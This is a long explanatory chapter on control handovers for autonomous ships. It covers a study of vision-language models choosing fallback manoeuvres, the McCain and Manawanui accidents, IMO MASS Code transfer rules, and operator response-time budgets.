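If the right fallback depends on the scene, software might choose it on the spot. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Foundation models on the bridge* with vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and answer in text. Conventional collision avoidance works from positions and speeds, so it can steer around a buoy but does not interpret a diver-down flag on that buoy, which warns of people under the water. The researchers designed their system to recognise such hazards and keep the vessel safe between the alert and the human override. To fit the 2024 draft of the MASS Code, the system never changes the voyage plan, and a human can always intervene.

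When an alert arrives, software takes one image from a forward-facing camera and marks the water in it. It then generates short, straight paths ahead of the vessel, discards any that leave the water or pass within 40 pixels of something else, and keeps up to 15 that are well spread out. It numbers these and draws them on the image. The number 0 means holding position. The model receives the marked image and must report, in at most 15 words each, what it sees, why that matters and what to do, then pick one number. The prompt tells it to prefer 0 when uncertain.

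The vessel follows the chosen path at 1 knot, without replanning, until the operator takes over or the alert clears. If the model takes too long or gives an invalid answer, or if no path is safe enough, the vessel holds position and notifies the remote operations centre. These defaults limit the effect of a bad answer, and the model can only choose from a list of manoeuvres that other software has already checked.

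The operator overrides the system with a joystick. The vessel's thrust is (1 − α) times the machine's command plus (0.5 + 0.5α) times the joystick input, where α rises from 0 to 1 over a set period. The researchers describe this as at least 50% human authority. But when the operator first touches the joystick, the machine's command still has full weight and the joystick input has half, so an equal and opposite input halves the thrust but does not reverse it. The gradual change lets the vessel return to automatic control if the signal drops midway, but it fits less well with the immediate override that the adopted Code calls for.

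#### Recognising the hazard

The test set had 40 harbour scenes, ten for each of four hazards: a diver-down flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. The flags and people were real, and the researchers added the fires and signs to real images with an AI image editor. They ran each of 21 combinations of model and settings three times per scene. Another model, GPT-5, scored each description from 0 to 1 against a human-written answer. Half the score was for recognising the hazard, and the rest was for explaining why it mattered and proposing a suitable action.

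GPT-5 at its highest reasoning effort scored 0.87 and took 59 seconds on average. At medium effort it got the same score in 30 seconds. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in 5.7 seconds, so the extra time improved the score only slightly. The average scores hide a weakness in recognising diver flags. The best score for these was 0.62, whereas nearly every model recognised fires. Some models mistook the flag for an ordinary buoy or marker, which is the kind of silent failure the system was meant to prevent.

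#### Choosing a path

The models did worse at choosing what to do. At least 11 people marked the paths they found acceptable in each scene, and a choice counted as acceptable if at least 60% of them had marked it. GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, with a majority vote over its three runs, performed best. The table compares it with two fixed rules that ignore the meaning of the scene.

| Hazard (ten scenes each) | Always hold position | Always take the path furthest to starboard | GPT-5, low effort |
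|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Diver-down flag | 10% | 70% | 60% |
| Person in the water | 40% | 70% | 50% |
| Warning sign | 70% | 10% | 80% |
| All 40 scenes | 45% | 50% | 68% |

Neither fixed rule works for every hazard. Holding position was acceptable in most of the sign scenes but in only one of the ten diver-flag scenes, and turning to starboard showed nearly the opposite pattern. The model did better overall because it did not do very badly on any type of hazard. But the raters did not accept its choice in 13 of 40 scenes, and always turning to starboard was acceptable more often than the model's choices both in scenes with diver flags and in those with people in the water.

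The 68% is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 52% to 80% that overlaps with those of both fixed rules. The researchers picked the best of 21 setups using the same scenes on which they report the result, which tends to inflate the top score. GPT-5 did not benefit from more reasoning, scoring 58% at medium effort and 55% at high effort. GPT-4.1 described the scenes well but had exactly the same scores as the hold-position rule for each type of hazard. It seems to have interpreted many of the scenes correctly but still selected holding position.

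For the ten fire scenes, the researchers also simulated how far the vessel would move from the fire. After 60 seconds, the model's choices had increased the distance by 3.5 metres on average, with results ranging from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres further away. Keeping course brought the vessel 4.3 metres closer on average and the starboard rule brought it 2.9 metres closer, while holding position left the distance unchanged. The model's gains are small, though a vessel moving at 1 knot covers only 31 metres in a minute.

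#### On the water

The team then ran the whole sequence five times on *milliAmpere1*, a five-metre research vessel, in a sheltered Norwegian harbour, with a diver flag as the hazard and an operator ashore. Someone triggered the alert by hand. The model took about 30 seconds to choose a path, and the vessel followed it. In each run the operator took over and brought the vessel safely to a dock.

None of the five operators had driven a vessel remotely before, and three had never driven a boat. Several did not fully understand whether the automation was acting or only suggesting an action. They found the model's text too long to read under time pressure, and often overlooked the map marker showing where the hazard had been detected. They asked to see the hazard and the vessel's path in the camera picture, where they were already looking.

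A separate, smaller test covered the automatic alert. A model summarises each camera image in a sentence, and software compares that sentence with descriptions of 1,000 ordinary scenes. This monitor caught all ten artificial hazards and raised false alarms on about 4% of 100 ordinary images. It can check an image every one or two seconds, so if the errors were spread evenly, an operator would get a false alarm every 25 to 50 seconds, which is far too often. Because successive images look alike, the errors would probably cluster, but the monitor would still need work before anyone could rely on it.

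Christensen and colleagues call the system a proof of concept. It cannot see behind or beside the vessel, and they did not test it at night, in rain or in glare. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may well be faster and better. The method assumes that the vessel starts from rest, when holding position is easy. A cargo ship at 12 knots would travel about 100 metres during GPT-5's 16 seconds of low-effort reasoning and 185 metres during the 30 seconds of the harbour runs, and would then have to stop before it could hold position. The models ran on remote servers, so a lost connection could disable the selector just when the ship needed a fallback. The researchers suggest using smaller models that could run on board.

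### Can a ship always do without a human for the first minutes?

Because a fallback can give people more time to respond, designers could adopt a strict rule that an autonomous ship should never need a human to act within seconds. There is a good case for this rule, because a design that needs someone to step in within 20 seconds relies partly on luck. The Code takes a similar position, calling for crew and operators to have ample time and sufficient information before they assume control.

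The main objection is that no fallback is safe everywhere. The harbour scenes support this on a small scale, as do the dangers of stopping, anchoring and turning. Christensen and colleagues likewise reject the simplest solution, stopping to wait for a human, because it is not always possible and can increase the risk.

The objection is correct, but the rule requires only that at least one fallback work at each point of the route, which need not be the same one throughout. The Code's record form already allows fallbacks to differ between phases of a voyage. For each mile of the route, a designer could work out where the ship would be if it entered its fallback there and nobody answered for 30 minutes. In open water, with five miles of room on every side and a current of 1.5 knots, a stopped ship would drift three quarters of a mile in that time, which is tolerable if traffic is light. In a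 channel 200 metres wide with the same current running across it, a ship that stopped in the middle would reach the edge in about two minutes.

In that channel, the ship has to keep moving along its track, which it can do only while its steering, positioning and sensors work. If a single fault could disable any of these, the envelope should exclude the channel unless someone is already at the controls or a tug is alongside. The rule is expensive because ports often lie behind such channels, and a ship that needs a crew for the last five miles saves less money than one that never needs a crew. I still expect the rule to be worth the expense on most routes, since the alternative is to rely on a quick rescue where there is the least room for error.

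Some emergencies fall outside the rule. A silent failure triggers no fallback, and a fallback can also fail. Other people can create a hazard faster than anyone ashore could respond. If a speedboat turns across the bow 200 metres ahead of a ship doing 12 knots, the ship reaches that point in about 32 seconds. An operator who has been watching another screen is unlikely to help in that time, so the ship's own collision avoidance has to deal with the speedboat.

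## How control passes from one station to another

A fallback state can give a ship time, but a person usually has to take control eventually. The transfer can itself cause an accident even when the steering works, as it did on two navy ships. In 2017, the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker about three minutes after steering control had moved by mistake from one seat on the bridge to the next. In 2024, the New Zealand navy ship *Manawanui* ran onto a reef while its crew tried to steer by hand with the autopilot still on.

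### Who starts a transfer, and who can refuse it

| Transfer | Who starts it | Can the receiver refuse or postpone it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | Either side, at a point agreed before the voyage | Yes | The crew take over from the navigation system before berthing |
| Handover | The machine, which has detected a problem | Yes, for a while | Fog is thickening and the system asks an operator ashore to steer |
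| Forced handover | The machine, with a hazard already developing | No | The navigation computer fails with a ferry half a mile ahead |
| Takeover | A human who has detected a problem | The machine should not be able to | An operator sees a boat that the system has missed |
| Between human stations | Either person | Usually | The bridge passes the steering to a remote operations centre |

A right to refuse a transfer is of little use if the ship has no safe fallback. Delay can also turn a planned transfer into what is effectively a forced one. Suppose an operator ashore is due to take control of a ship two nautical miles before a narrow channel. At 12 knots, the ship will reach the channel in ten minutes. If the operator spends eight of those minutes on another ship, only two remain for the handover.

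A takeover usually happens through an override, which IMO's MASS Code defines as taking control of a function under autonomous or remote operation. An officer on board can therefore override a colleague ashore as well as the software.

Neither accident fits the table. Nobody on the *John S. McCain* decided to transfer the steering, and the crew of the *Manawanui* acted as if they had taken control when they had not.

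### A sound transfer, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a coastal cargo ship is navigating autonomously at 12 knots with its engine at 110 revolutions per minute. A current is pushing it sideways, so the system is holding 4 degrees of starboard rudder. An operator ashore is due to take over before a difficult bend.

1. The system requests the transfer. It names the functions (steering and propulsion), the station that should take them and the latest moment for an answer.
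2. The system shares the state of the ship and its own intentions. The operator sees the traffic, the current and any faults, and also learns that the system was about to turn 20 degrees to starboard to pass behind a ferry. Speed and heading stay on the display after the transfer, but the planned turn is lost unless the system passes it on.
3. The operator or the software sets the controls at the desk to match the ship, with 4 degrees of starboard rudder and 110 revolutions.
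4. The operator accepts control, having taken the time needed to understand the situation.
5. The system switches both functions at the same moment, so that one station gains control exactly as the other loses it.
6. Both sides confirm the change. The displays name the new station, and the operator orders a few degrees of rudder and watches the rudder indicator, because a lamp on the desk shows only that the switch has worked.
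7. The previous controller, here the navigation system, keeps monitoring for a few minutes and stays ready to take control back.

If the transfer takes two minutes, the ship travels 740 metres, so the request has to come well before the bend. Matching the controls and testing the rudder are easy to skip because most transfers work without them. Software can match the controls automatically so that the switch leaves the rudder and engine where they were, which control engineers call a bumpless transfer.

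Conventional ships already have a simpler version of this discipline. *Use of auto pilot* (1977), in the US Code of Federal Regulations, applies when a ship uses its autopilot in dense traffic, poor visibility or other hazardous conditions. The master must ensure that manual steering is available immediately and that a competent person is ready to take over. The officer of the watch must make or supervise each changeover, so one person is always responsible for knowing who or what is steering.

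### The Code's rules on transfer and override

IMO sets five conditions for a safe transfer in the Code's chapter on remote operations:

- The control stations, the remote operations centres and the ship can exchange and synchronise all necessary information.
- A transfer remains possible while a centre or station is failing, recovering or dealing with an emergency.
- Two locations cannot exercise control at the same time.
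- The centre and the ship both show clearly where control lies.
- The ship does not go out of control during the transfer.

A separate provision for a simple, independent and immediate override covers every location that can control navigation. Under the Code, crew and remote operators should also be prepared at all times to take over autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task". Nobody could meet that standard if it were read literally. Under another, more workable provision, software should let people take over in a time frame that minimises risk and disruption, and should give them feedback on their orders, with confirmation where necessary.

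If intruders compromise a remote operations centre, control must pass from it, whatever the people at the desk want. A separate mechanism should cut the centre's link to the ship, which then enters a fallback state until another secure centre, or someone on board, can take control.

The wording of the five conditions leaves gaps. The rule against control from two locations can't apply to the ship as a whole, because the Code allows an engineer ashore to run the machinery while an officer on the bridge steers. It presumably applies to each function separately, but the Code does not specify whether the two throttles on a ship with two propellers count as one function or two.

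"Location" is also imprecise. The Code lets a single control station include several positions, so two people side by side could be unsure which of them controls the rudder while the display correctly reads "bridge". The display also might not show whether a person or the software is steering from there. The concept of operations sets out the division of work, but an officer in trouble will look at the console first.

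The chapter on remote operations applies when a remote operations centre has duties towards the ship. When a crew shares the work with an autonomous navigation system and no centre is involved, the override provision and the general principles on human control apply instead. These call for unambiguous information but do not explicitly require the bridge to show who has control, a gap that one sentence in a mandatory code could close.

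### How a transfer fails

The Code's chapter on risk assessment refers designers to STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), a method for finding hazards in how people and machines control a process. For each command, the analyst asks what would happen if it were not given, given when it was unsafe, given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stopped too soon or continued too long. Asking these questions about the command "transfer the steering" reveals five failures that matter at sea.

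**Nobody is in control** if the first station releases the rudder before the second has accepted it, or if the switching equipment breaks. The cargo ship *BBC Africa* lost steering while leaving the Houston Ship Channel in August 2023 and hit a moored bulk carrier. According to Insurance Journal's *NTSB* (2025), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the accident to a failed component in the steering control system. The crew had found nothing wrong in their tests before departure, and the steering had been working from a control position on the port bridge wing. The operator later replaced three parts that could have caused the failure. According to MarineLink, these included the relays behind the push buttons that a station uses to take command. Every station added as a backup needs switching equipment of this kind, which adds parts that can fail.

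Sometimes two stations both believe they have control. If the system follows whichever order came last, the rudder swings back and forth as their orders conflict. If it follows only one station, the person at the other gives orders that have no effect. It is just as dangerous for each person to think the other is steering, because the ship then keeps following the last order it received.

**The two stations' settings do not match when control passes.** The example ship needs 4 degrees of starboard rudder to go straight. If the new station's wheel is centred, the ship starts to drift off course as control passes, when the new operator is least likely to know what is normal.

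**Someone is mistaken about the mode.** Mode confusion is a false belief about which mode a system is in or who is controlling it. The person who is confused has trouble noticing because it looks like a breakdown when the officer turns the wheel and nothing happens. The officer then tries to fix a fault that doesn't exist, perhaps by starting a spare pump or sending someone to the steering compartment, when pressing one button would solve the problem.

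**A ship can return to automatic control without the operator noticing.** Suppose a remote operator is steering around a yacht when the radio link drops for three seconds. The navigation system resumes control, as it should, and starts turning the ship back towards its original track. When the link returns, the operator is still holding the joystick, unaware of the change. An alert would help, as would requiring the operator to accept control again before the joystick works.

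### The *John S. McCain*, 21 August 2017

The *John S. McCain* was entering the Singapore Strait before dawn, in calm weather, at about 20 knots. The crew could steer it from five stations, two of which, the helm and the lee helm, were next to each other on the bridge. According to *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), the official investigation by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, the rules for moving control between stations depended on the steering mode. In backup manual mode, which bypassed the steering computer, any station could take over steering without permission from the station that had it.

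According to the shipping news site gCaptain, the new control system, installed a year earlier, kept reporting steering problems that were mostly false alarms. The captain came to distrust it and often ordered backup manual mode, which cut out some of the automation. He did so again at 04:36 that morning, and in changing modes the crew switched off a safeguard unrelated to the false alarms.

At 05:19 the captain noticed that the helmsman was struggling to hold the course and work the throttles at the same time. He ordered the lee helm to take the throttles, a change that nobody had discussed at the briefing the day before. The US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* includes a log of what happened next, timed to the second.

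| Time | Event | Course |
|---|---|---|
| 05:20:39 | The lee helm takes the steering, and the rudder moves to the centre | about 230° |
| 05:20:47 | The lee helm takes the port throttle; the starboard throttle stays at the helm | about 230° |
| 05:21:00 | The helmsman reports a loss of steering; the tanker *Alnic MC* is 530 metres away | 229° |
| 05:22:04 | The lee helm takes the starboard throttle | 216° |
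| 05:22:07 | On an order to slow down, the lee helm slows the port propeller only | 216° |
| 05:23:01 | The aft steering station takes the steering; the tanker is 340 metres away | 194° |
| 05:23:16 | The helm takes the steering back | between 192° and 183° |
| 05:23:24 | The lee helm matches the throttles | 183° |
| 05:23:27 | Aft steering takes the steering again | about 182° |
| 05:23:44 | Starboard rudder has almost stopped the turn | 177° |
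| 05:23:58 | The tanker's bow strikes the destroyer's port side | |

Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

The helmsman had been holding between 1 and 4 degrees of starboard rudder against the current. When the steering moved to the lee helm, the rudder centred itself and the ship began to turn slowly to port. It is still unclear who moved the steering. According to Soule's summary of the NTSB's report, the lee helmsman and the supervisor beside him both said they had been transferring thrust.

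The helmsman could not steer and reported a loss of steering, which the bridge team accepted without checking. They switched to spare steering units and sent people to the aft station, both reasonable responses to a mechanical failure. The first step in the emergency procedure was to press an override button. According to Paradies (2019), the helmsman believed that the button sent control to the aft station. The officer in charge of the watch believed that it only selected manual mode, and she thought they could skip it because the ship was, she believed, already in that mode. The Singaporean investigators describe the button as a way for the aft station to take control of the steering. If it worked the same way on the bridge, pressing it would probably have returned control of the rudder to the helmsman with three minutes to spare.

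The order to slow down then made the turn worse. The two throttles were normally linked, so that moving one moved both, but the transfer had unlinked them. When the lee helmsman lowered the speed on a touchscreen, only the port propeller slowed. The starboard propeller kept pushing at nearly full power for more than a minute and swung the ship further to port, into the tanker's path.

The last transfers of steering added more port rudder. The US Navy found that the helmsman at the aft station took control without checking the rudder order there, which stood at 33 degrees to port. According to the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, the crew at the aft station had put the rudder over as a test and did not centre it before changing mode. In both accounts, the crew transferred control without first matching the settings. The Navy counted this as the fifth transfer of steering, and three of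 the five came within 26 seconds.

Other ships could not tell what was happening. The destroyer switched on the lights that signal a ship cannot manoeuvre, but gave no warning by radio or whistle. The tanker's master assumed a warship would be fast enough to pass ahead. The tanker was on autopilot, although its management company's rules called for manual steering in the strait. A crewman was standing by the wheel, waiting for an order to switch to manual steering.

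### Training or design?

The investigations agree on the sequence but differ on what mattered most. The Navy blamed poor judgement by the captain and a crew that did not know the steering system. Several sailors had come on loan from a ship with different controls. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. According to the military news site Task & Purpose, the NTSB also found that transferring each propeller's throttle separately was needlessly complex, that the lee helmsman could not feel on the touchscreen when the throttles no longer matched, and that the design made the operators' errors more likely.

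If training was the main problem, remote operations centres might fix it with a few days in a simulator. But even a trained operator will eventually make a mistake with a design that moves half of a function at a time, so the NTSB's criticism deserves more weight than the Navy's report gave it. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) reports that the Navy later decided to refit its destroyers with physical throttles, after surveys in which crews overwhelmingly preferred them. The surveys measured preference, so they could not show that physical throttles prevent accidents.

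The accident is good evidence that a routine transfer of control can create an emergency on a ship with no faults. It also shows how a wrong diagnosis can go uncorrected on a bridge full of people, including the captain and his deputy. It cannot show how often transfers cause emergencies, because nobody counts the ones that go well.

The destroyer had no autonomous navigation system. Software could have held a course and adjusted the throttles together without the strain that prompted the transfer. But the destroyer had extra crew who could help. One person reached the aft station within a minute of the alarm, and the deputy noticed that the ship wasn't slowing as it should. An uncrewed ship has nobody to send aft, and one operator ashore might be the only person watching.

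### Immediate override or agreed exchange

The destroyer's backup manual mode was independent of the steering computer and let any station take the rudder at once, which is close to what the MASS Code calls for in an override. But this also meant that a station could take control by mistake, and NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* concludes that the mode removed a safeguard against inadvertent transfer.

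Requiring agreement has the opposite weakness. The station that has to release control may be on fire or cut off, or the person there may have collapsed, and waiting indefinitely for an answer is not acceptable. Even when everyone responds, a ship at 15 knots travels 77 metres during a ten-second exchange, though that delay is usually tolerable.

On the *John S. McCain*, the crew made a routine transfer with the system set up as if for an emergency. A better arrangement would keep the two procedures separate. Ordinary transfers would need a request and an acceptance. An emergency override would need nobody's consent, but it would require an action that people do not perform by accident, such as lifting a cover and holding a button for a second or two. The station that lost control would get an alert, and all parts of the function would transfer at once.

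Designers also have to decide what the rudder does after an override. If an officer takes over because the system is turning the ship towards a shoal, keeping the current rudder angle lets the bad turn continue until the officer moves the wheel. Centring the rudder would end that turn, but an automatic return to centre caused the destroyer's turn. Keeping the angle is probably the better default, because the officer has already seen the turn and is about to correct it. A third option is to blend the two sets of commands for a short time, as the joystick tested by Christensen and colleagues does. This makes the change less abrupt, but when the operator is ashore it briefly leaves two locations in control, which the Code rules out.

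The NTSB found that changing the set-up of critical controls close to other vessels had increased the risk of an accident. The criteria for changing mode in the concept of operations could bar routine transfers when another ship will pass close by within, say, ten minutes. This would stop crews from using a transfer to relieve a helmsman who cannot cope in traffic, which was why the captain ordered this one, but it would push them to divide the work before they reach the strait. The Navy's finding also supports preparing earlier, since specialist helmsmen were not due on the bridge until 06:00, 40 minutes after the ship entered the traffic lane, and the captain had turned down advice to call them sooner.

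### The *Manawanui*, 5 October 2024

The *Manawanui* was surveying the seabed off the south coast of Upolu, Samoa, with 75 people on board. It was working in a box-shaped area in winds of up to 25 knots, according to the Otago Daily Times' *'Series of human errors' blamed for Manawanui sinking*. The ship had azimuth thrusters, which are propellers that swivel to push in any direction, so the same controls set thrust and steering.

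The shipping newspaper DCN reports that at about 6.15 pm the ship was half a nautical mile south of a reef and heading towards it at 6 knots. At that speed it would reach the reef in five minutes. The crew moved the thruster controls to turn to starboard, but the autopilot was still engaged and the ship kept its heading. They concluded that the controls had failed.

The ship hit the reef at 11 knots and travelled 365 metres, according to Newstalk ZB's *Final report into why HMNZS Manawanui hit Samoan reef and sunk*. It had nearly doubled its speed since the attempted turn, and at 11 knots a ship covers half a mile in less than three minutes. The increase in speed suggests the thrusters still responded to power commands while the autopilot controlled the direction. To the people at the controls, this could easily have looked like a partial breakdown.

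The crew searched the ship and found no flooding, but calculations indicated that it was no longer stable. The decision to abandon ship came at about 6.46 pm, roughly 30 minutes after the grounding, according to the New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim Court of Inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released*. Everyone got off, and the ship caught fire, capsized and sank the next morning.

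Checking that the ship was under manual control would have exposed the mistake. Rear Admiral Garin Golding, then head of the New Zealand navy, said the standard procedure for a thruster failure should have prompted the crew to make this check. Baird Maritime's *Three Royal New Zealand Navy officers to face court martial* quotes him as saying they did not. The final inquiry, published in April 2025, confirmed the cause and found 12 further contributing factors. The Otago Daily Times's *Charges laid over sinking of HMNZS Manawanui* lists charges of negligence against three officers. The captain has denied the charges against her.

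Both crews looked for a mechanical fault before establishing who or what was steering. A procedure can require that check first, but people under pressure skip steps, as these crews did. The console could also prompt the check. If someone moves a lever at a station that does not have control, the display beside it could immediately show "autopilot steering" and offer a button to take over. Alternatively, a firm movement of the lever could disengage the autopilot, as pressing the brake pedal switches off a car's cruise control. That would have worked on the *Manawanui*, but a sleeve caught on a lever could then take a ship off course without anyone noticing.

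The accident is less informative about the decisions an autonomous navigation system would make. The autopilot held a heading regardless of the reef, whereas a system responsible for avoiding groundings should turn away or stop. The ship was also there to survey waters that nobody had properly charted, which would be outside the operational envelope of most cargo ships. Mode confusion on an autonomous ship may therefore begin less dramatically, when the system makes a reasonable turn but the operator has ordered a different one. An operator ashore would have to work out the reason from a screen, without feeling the ship speed up or seeing a reef through a window.

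## Time available and time needed

When the crew of the *Manawanui* first tried to turn away from the reef, they had enough time to disengage the autopilot but spent it on a wrong diagnosis. An operator who gets a call for help from an autonomous ship must also work out what is wrong and act before the ship runs out of room to manoeuvre.

### The two quantities

Time available runs from the alert to the last moment at which a manoeuvre still avoids the accident. For two ships approaching each other at steady speeds, the calculation is simple:

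*time available = (distance at the alert − distance at the last effective manoeuvre) ÷ closing speed*

Ships respond slowly, so the last chance to avoid a collision comes well before it would happen. After the rudder goes over, a large ship keeps moving almost along its old track for a while. Once it is on a course 30 degrees to starboard at 15 knots, it moves sideways at about 230 metres a minute. A ship that has to move 300 metres sideways must therefore start its turn roughly two minutes before the collision would happen.

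Time needed runs from the alert until the human has understood, decided and given an effective order. It has six parts:

1. Signal delay, the time the alert takes to reach the person, which a poor radio link can lengthen.
2. Noticing the alert, perhaps while busy with another ship.
3. Understanding what is wrong, where the other vessels are and what they are about to do.
4. Deciding on a manoeuvre.
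5. Ordering it, which may include taking control first.
6. Checking that the ship is doing what the person ordered.

Someone who is away from the controls also needs time to reach them. The total time needed includes checking that an order has taken effect, because if it hasn't, the person must return to the third step with less time left, as happened to the helmsman of the *John S. McCain*.

A handover is sound only if the time available exceeds the time needed with a margin for slow cases, because averages can hide failures. Suppose that 90 of every 100 handovers take 30 seconds and the other ten take 130 seconds. An alert 60 seconds ahead exceeds the average of 40 seconds but still comes too late in ten cases out of 100. The slow cases also tend to be the difficult ones, because a confusing situation takes a person longer to understand. The software may also have taken longer to recognise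 it, which leaves the operator less time.

### Two ships meeting head-on

Suppose two ships approach head-on at 15 knots each, closing half a nautical mile every minute, and must start turning by the time they are one nautical mile apart to avoid a collision. An alert at two nautical miles leaves two minutes before the turn must start.

An operator seated at the controls who needs 20 to 60 seconds can act with at least a minute to spare. A master on call elsewhere on the ship probably can't. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), asked 47 masters how long they need to reach the bridge and understand an emergency, and the average answer was 2.9 minutes. By then the ships would be little more than half a mile apart, and the last chance to turn would have passed almost a minute earlier. The longest answer was ten minutes. The ships close by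 five miles in that time, so the system would have to call that master when the ships were still six miles apart.

For these two ships, a conventional radar alarm set to twelve minutes would also sound at six miles, giving the slowest master enough time but no margin. Moving the alert from two miles to four triples the time available, from two minutes to six, because the last mile is useless in either case.

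The result depends heavily on where the last effective turn begins. For less agile ships, that turn might have to begin at 1.5 miles, and an alert at two miles would then leave the operator one minute. Avoiding contact is also a low standard, because COLREG calls for action in ample time. An officer might want to turn at four miles so that the other ship sees the turn early. An operator alerted at two miles can still prevent the collision, but it is too late for the early turn that good seamanship calls for.

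Distances are much shorter in a harbour. Suppose a small ferry and a motorboat are each doing 5 knots when the motorboat comes out from behind a moored ship 150 metres ahead of the ferry. They close at about 5 metres a second. If the last effective manoeuvre begins at 30 metres, the operator has 23 seconds, which is tight even for someone at the controls. But a small ferry can stop within a few lengths, which halves the closing speed and roughly doubles the time. The ferry has less time than the cargo ships but a better fallback, so its safety depends less on a quick operator.

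### Rødseth's deadline and maximum response time

The Norwegian researcher Rødseth and several co-authors have proposed a similar comparison as a condition for letting a ship navigate by itself. *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer* (Fjørtoft and Rødseth, 2020) defines the maximum response time as the time from the system's warning until the operator can respond correctly. It compares this with a response deadline, the shortest time that might pass between the system detecting a potential problem and having to start a fallback. Rødseth and Wennersberg later defined the deadline as how far ahead the automation can reliably predict that it will not need the operator. They require the deadline to be longer than the maximum response time under the prevailing conditions.

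The rule compares the shortest time available with the longest time needed, so it avoids the problem with averages. The 2020 deadline also falls before the time available runs out, which leaves room for the fallback. If the ship in the head-on example has to start its fallback at 1.5 miles, an alert at two miles gives the operator one minute instead of two. This seems a good trade, since the ship will already have started its fallback if the operator misses the deadline.

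Rødseth and Wennersberg derive three ways of dividing the work between the operator and the automation. Outside the automation's operational design domain, the operator is in control and must be able to act at once. Inside it, the operator must keep paying attention if the automation can handle the situation but cannot predict for how much longer. The operator is free to do other things only where the automation can predict its limits further ahead than the operator's response time. They call this third arrangement constrained autonomy, because the automation must stay within part of its design domain.

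Suppose, for example, that a ship's cameras need two miles of visibility, and fog is reducing visibility by a mile every ten minutes. An operator who needs two minutes to take over must be alerted when visibility is still 2.2 miles, and a sleeping master who needs 20 minutes must be alerted at four miles. Comparing the time available with the time needed would give the minimum lead time for each ship and staffing arrangement, which IMO's MASS Code does not specify.

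It might also make approval easier to transfer. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021) point out in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* that approval guidelines focus on a ship's particular operations and area, so a ship that moves elsewhere may need a costly new approval. A company that knows its operators' response times could keep those figures and recalculate only the deadlines for the new route.

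Response times have no natural maximum, because an operator may be slow, asleep or ill, and may never answer. Designers have to pick a cut-off, such as the time within which 99% of responses arrive, and rely on the fallback beyond it. To find that cut-off, researchers would need about 300 trials just to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one response from the slowest 1%.

Nobody has data on that scale, so the published values are mostly judgements. Fjørtoft and Rødseth suggest less than ten seconds for an operator who is overseeing the ship. They suggest less than 120 seconds for one who is at the controls but busy with other work, or whom a remote operations centre has to call away from other tasks, and less than ten minutes for someone elsewhere and possibly asleep. They base these values on experience with conventional shipping and expect research to change them. Three years later, Rødseth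 and Wennersberg halved the figure for a remote operator and doubled the one for sleeping crew. They cited experiments in which seven seconds seemed enough for car drivers, but acknowledged that gaining awareness on a ship is a different process. Parhizkar (2021) notes more generally that decision-makers in an emergency have to estimate how long important tasks will take, and that these estimates are prone to error.

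### How long people take

For people already at the controls, the most relevant experiment is by Shyshova and colleagues (2024), who studied takeovers on highly automated inland vessels. According to Christensen and colleagues' summary of the first results, takeovers can be expected to take more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. Real traffic is more complicated, so 20 seconds is better read as a lower limit than as a typical value. In the harbour example, a takeover of 20 seconds would leave the ferry's operator three seconds.

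Wróbel and colleagues note that figures of around 20 seconds or more assume that the person is already in the control room. They considered instead a small crew that stays on board and does not have to watch the ship, but comes when the system calls. Engineers already work this way on ships with unattended engine rooms, where the duty engineer can rest in a cabin.

No such ships were available to study, so the researchers treated ordinary ships as autonomous. This is a fair description from the master's point of view, because the ship sails without the master's involvement until an officer calls. The master then has to identify the problem, judge how urgent it is and take over. Of the 47 masters who answered the online questionnaire, 38 had gone to the bridge for emergencies, on average about 11 times in their careers.

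The masters generally thought they needed 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. The longest estimates were ten minutes for an emergency and 30 for a routine call. The researchers also asked how much time there had been to avert the hazard on particular occasions.

| Occasion | Time needed (average) | Time available (average) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent emergency call | 3.2 minutes | 10.3 minutes | 7.1 minutes |
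| Most stressful emergency call | 3.1 minutes | 8.1 minutes | 5.0 minutes |

These averages are reassuring, but they don't show how often a master who was slow to arrive also had little time. The slowest emergency estimate, ten minutes, is longer than the 8.1 minutes available on average in the most stressful cases, and masters were no quicker in those cases. Wróbel and colleagues think masters come as fast as they can and judge the urgency only when they reach the bridge. If so, a louder or more alarming call will not bring them sooner.

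Nine of the 47 respondents said they needed five minutes in an emergency, and eight of those nine had last served on container ships, which are fast. At 18 knots, a ship covers 1.5 nautical miles in five minutes. If another ship is approaching head-on at the same speed, the distance between them shrinks by three nautical miles in that time.

The masters' estimates had almost no correlation with their experience (-0.007). A company probably can't solve the problem by putting only its most senior masters on call, although the survey measured how soon masters think they can take control, not how well they do it.

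#### Alarms and briefings

In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 masters rated the officer's handover as effective, nine as partly effective and one as ineffective. Eighteen rated the messages and alarms from the bridge equipment as effective, eight as partly effective and 11 as ineffective. In the most recent cases, 32 rated the officer's handover as effective and five as partly effective, while nine said the alarm system had not helped them.

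The comparison somewhat understates the alarms' usefulness, because their main purpose is to attract the attention of an officer already on watch, and a master who has just heard a good briefing may not need them. But on an autonomous ship with nobody on the bridge, the alarms would also have to replace the officer's briefing. The masters estimated about three minutes for situations in which someone could usually explain what was happening, so a master who arrived at an empty bridge might well need longer.

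The most stressful calls to masters were most often about collision avoidance, even though masters are the most experienced navigators aboard. The researchers suspect that officers called the masters too late. Software could call at a fixed distance or time, so an officer's reluctance to wake the master would not delay the call.

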